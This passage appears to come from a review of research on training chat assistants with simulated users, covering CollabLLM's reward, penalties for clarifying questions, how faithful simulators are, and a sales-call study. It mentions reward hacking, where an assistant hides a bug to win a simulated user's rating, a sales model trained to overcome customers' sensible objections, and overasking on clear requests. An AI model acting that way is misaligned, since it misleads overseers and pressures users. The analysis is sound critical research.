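To score a possible reply, CollabLLM simulates what could happen after it. A language model that knows the goal plays the user, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The program then scores the whole conversation and averages over several simulated continuations. The score is

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement,

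where a *token* is a word or part of a word, λ sets the charge for each one, and a judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Task success depends on the final document or answer, which the user's messages help to shape, so this is a shared reward with a charge for the user's time.

The token penalty covers what the user reads and writes, but it never exceeds 1. If λ, the penalty per token, were 1/4,000, a conversation of 3,000 tokens would lose 0.75, and conversations of 4,000 and 10,000 tokens would both lose 1. The assistant therefore has no reason to be brief once a conversation has reached the cap. Counting tokens also gives a page of code that the user can skim the same penalty as a page of difficult questions.

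An example from Wu and colleagues shows why looking ahead to later turns matters. A user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other asked about the user's preferences. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a measure of task success, since the code was wrong and the question wasn't an answer. With two or three simulated turns added, the question scored much higher.

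Wu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. All the conversations were with simulated users.

| Task | Success: instructed | Success: CollabLLM | Tokens: instructed | Tokens: CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (overlap with a target article) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Code (tests passed) | 11.0% | 13.0% | 1,510 | 1,310 |
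| Mathematics (correct answers) | 12.5% | 16.5% | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The paper's average improvement of 18.5% is relative to these low starting scores, and the absolute gains are between 2 and 4 points. Engagement rose 46% on average, but training rewarded engagement directly.

The study with real users is better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with added instructions. Among those who used CollabLLM, 57% rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the original model. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% sooner than those with the original model and 15.6% sooner than those with the instructed one. Everyone had to exchange at least eight turns, which could have hidden some of the time that a quick assistant would save.

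Participants complained of opposite faults. One said the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the instructed model kept asking the same questions, and a CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

### Setting a price on questions

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask them too often. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

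Other researchers set an explicit penalty for each question the assistant asks. *PACT* (2026) does this for household-style robots that help the same person over several days, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) for programming and database tasks, and *When and What to Ask* (2026) for chat. In the table, c is the penalty the robot's designer sets for asking.

| What the assistant does | *PACT* | *HiL-Bench* | *When and What to Ask* |
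|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a useful question | 1 − c | 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Asks a useless question | −c | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Goes ahead without asking | 1 if right, −1 if a question was needed | A condition on the final reward discourages this | −2.0 before the last turn |

These numbers determine how sure the assistant must be that a question is needed before it asks. In PACT, if a question is needed with probability q and the penalty for asking is c, the average reward is q − c for asking and 1 − 2q for going ahead. Asking is therefore better when q is above (1 + c)/3, which is 33% if c is 0, 40% if c is 0.2 and 50% if c is 0.5. In HiL-Bench, the average reward for the question itself is positive when the question has more than a 25% chance of being useful.

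The chat reward encourages asking questions much more strongly, since even a useless question scores higher than an early answer. This suits its training data, in which every request is missing some information. On complete requests, the same reward would teach the model to delay answers it already had. The designers also deduct 2.0 if the model is still asking on the last turn, to stop it from asking forever.

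A fixed reward per useful question encourages the model to ask several at once, since any one of them might succeed. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) calls this the "shotgun effect" and uses a format reward of 1 for a turn with exactly one question, 0.5 for two and 0 for more. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead rewards a question according to how much it raises the estimated likelihood of the right answer. If a question raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 3, or about 1.1. A question that adds no information earns about 0, but this term alone doesn't penalize a question that takes the user an hour to answer.

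In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalize the model for asking questions that take the user effort to answer. They made precise requests vague and gave the original versions to a simulated user. A question is easy if the original request contains the answer. It is medium if the user has to think and then admits to not knowing, and hard if the user would have to consult documents or code. The model gains 0.05 if all its questions are easy, and loses 0.1 for each medium question and 0.5 for each hard one. Other terms reward completing the task and following the user's preferences about how to communicate.

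On a task that involved finding which parts of a program needed changing, the results were:

| Training | Task score | Sessions that demanded little of the user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and preferences, no effort term | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The effort term doubled the share of undemanding sessions without lowering the task score. The model couldn't achieve this just by asking no questions, because a wrong solution to a vague request counted as demanding if the model hadn't asked anything. On a web research task, the effort term raised the share only from 44.8% to 47.7%.

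However, the penalty for hard questions does not always lower the reward. The training formula limits each total reward to between 0 and 1, so a model that fails the task completely can score 0 whether it asks one hard question or five.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measures the burden of an assistant's questions but does not train on that measure. Each question gets a penalty of one unit of attention, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being avoidable. The tests subtract λ times this penalty from the task reward. With λ at 0.03, a clear and necessary question is worth asking if it raises the expected task reward by more than 3 points out of 100. For a question with the maximum penalty, the threshold is 9 points. When people compared two conversations with the same number of questions and had a preference, they agreed with the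 measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

The researchers also limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, while the models kept 86–94% of their task reward. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on λ, which varies between users. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 were the most skilled at asking, gaining more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model.

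### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all these rewards depend on a simulated user, as the Minecraft assistants depended on a human model. Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by training assistants that differed only in that respect. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

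The researchers then asked 283 people to complete writing tasks. On each of at least five turns, a participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one and continued from there.

| Comparison | How often people chose the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
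| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

"Untrained" here means the ordinary chat model from which both assistants started. Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no measurable difference to real people. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the fitted simulator, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that simulator. A designer who tested the first assistant only with its training partner would have badly overestimated its performance.

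Suh and colleagues think role-playing models are too cooperative and predictable. Real users leave things out, change direction and get annoyed. The role-playing models did better on a benchmark of real requests when they started from real opening messages and were given personalities, such as an impatient user, but this didn't close the gap. Making the model larger brought a significant gain for fitted models but not for role-playing ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) also found that giving simulators profiles of users raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77.

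These results are hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people. The two projects used different models and rewards, and CollabLLM penalized length. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and no experiment has separated them. The newer study is also a limited guide to choosing a reward. Its participants compared single replies, so the win rates don't show whether the finished documents were closer to what people wanted.

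Instead of using a separate judge, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, train the simulated user to rate each reply before writing its next message, and use that rating as the reward. This more than halved the computation needed for training. The trained assistant met 41.4% of the requirements on a benchmark, compared with 41.1% when a judge supplied the reward and 28.8% before training. The researchers haven't tested the assistant with live users.

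The saving removes one advantage of Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal. The simulated user considers only what a real user could notice, so an assistant can still get a high rating by hiding a bug that a judge with hidden tests could catch.

### Teaching with the hidden information

A training program that knows the user's goal can do more than score the result. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) study sales calls in which a model tries to sign up restaurants and couriers for a food-delivery company. Each simulated customer has three to six hidden concerns, such as money, and becomes more willing to accept only as the model resolves them.

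The researchers argue that rewards alone can't make a passive model take the initiative, because training can only reinforce behaviour the model already produces. (They call this "reward shaping", but mean designed rewards in general, not the potential-based kind.) To fix this, they have the model calculate the probabilities of its next words twice, once with the customer's concerns in its input and once without. Training pulls the second set of probabilities towards the first, so the model learns to act as if it had guessed the concerns from the conversation, which is all the finished model is given.

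For a model with 4 billion parameters calling restaurants, the results were:

| Training | Concerns resolved | Calls that ended in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 20.2% |
| Reward for the final outcome | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| Rewards for the outcome and for each turn | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Imitating a larger model that can't see the concerns | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Imitating itself with the concerns in view | 44.6% | 38.7% |
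| Imitating itself with the concerns in view, plus both rewards | 51.9% | 46.3% |

Seeing the concerns helped more than having a larger model to copy, which supports the main claim. The paper's further claim that "no amount of sampling or reward shaping" could achieve the same is too strong, since the pilot study behind it used 16 samples per conversation and names only one training algorithm. The rewards also helped, since without them the model became pushier, with a higher score for initiative but fewer acceptances.

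The finding is a reason to use θ in assistance games to teach the assistant as well as to calculate its reward. AssistanceZero already does this by training its goal predictor on the true blueprints. But the sales task isn't an assistance game. The reward is +1 if the customer accepts and −1 if they refuse, whether or not the offer is good for them. The simulator penalizes overpromising, which rules out some of the worst tactics, but the model is still rewarded for overcoming a customer's sensible objection. An assistant would need to be rewarded for doing what the customer wanted, even if that meant ending the call.
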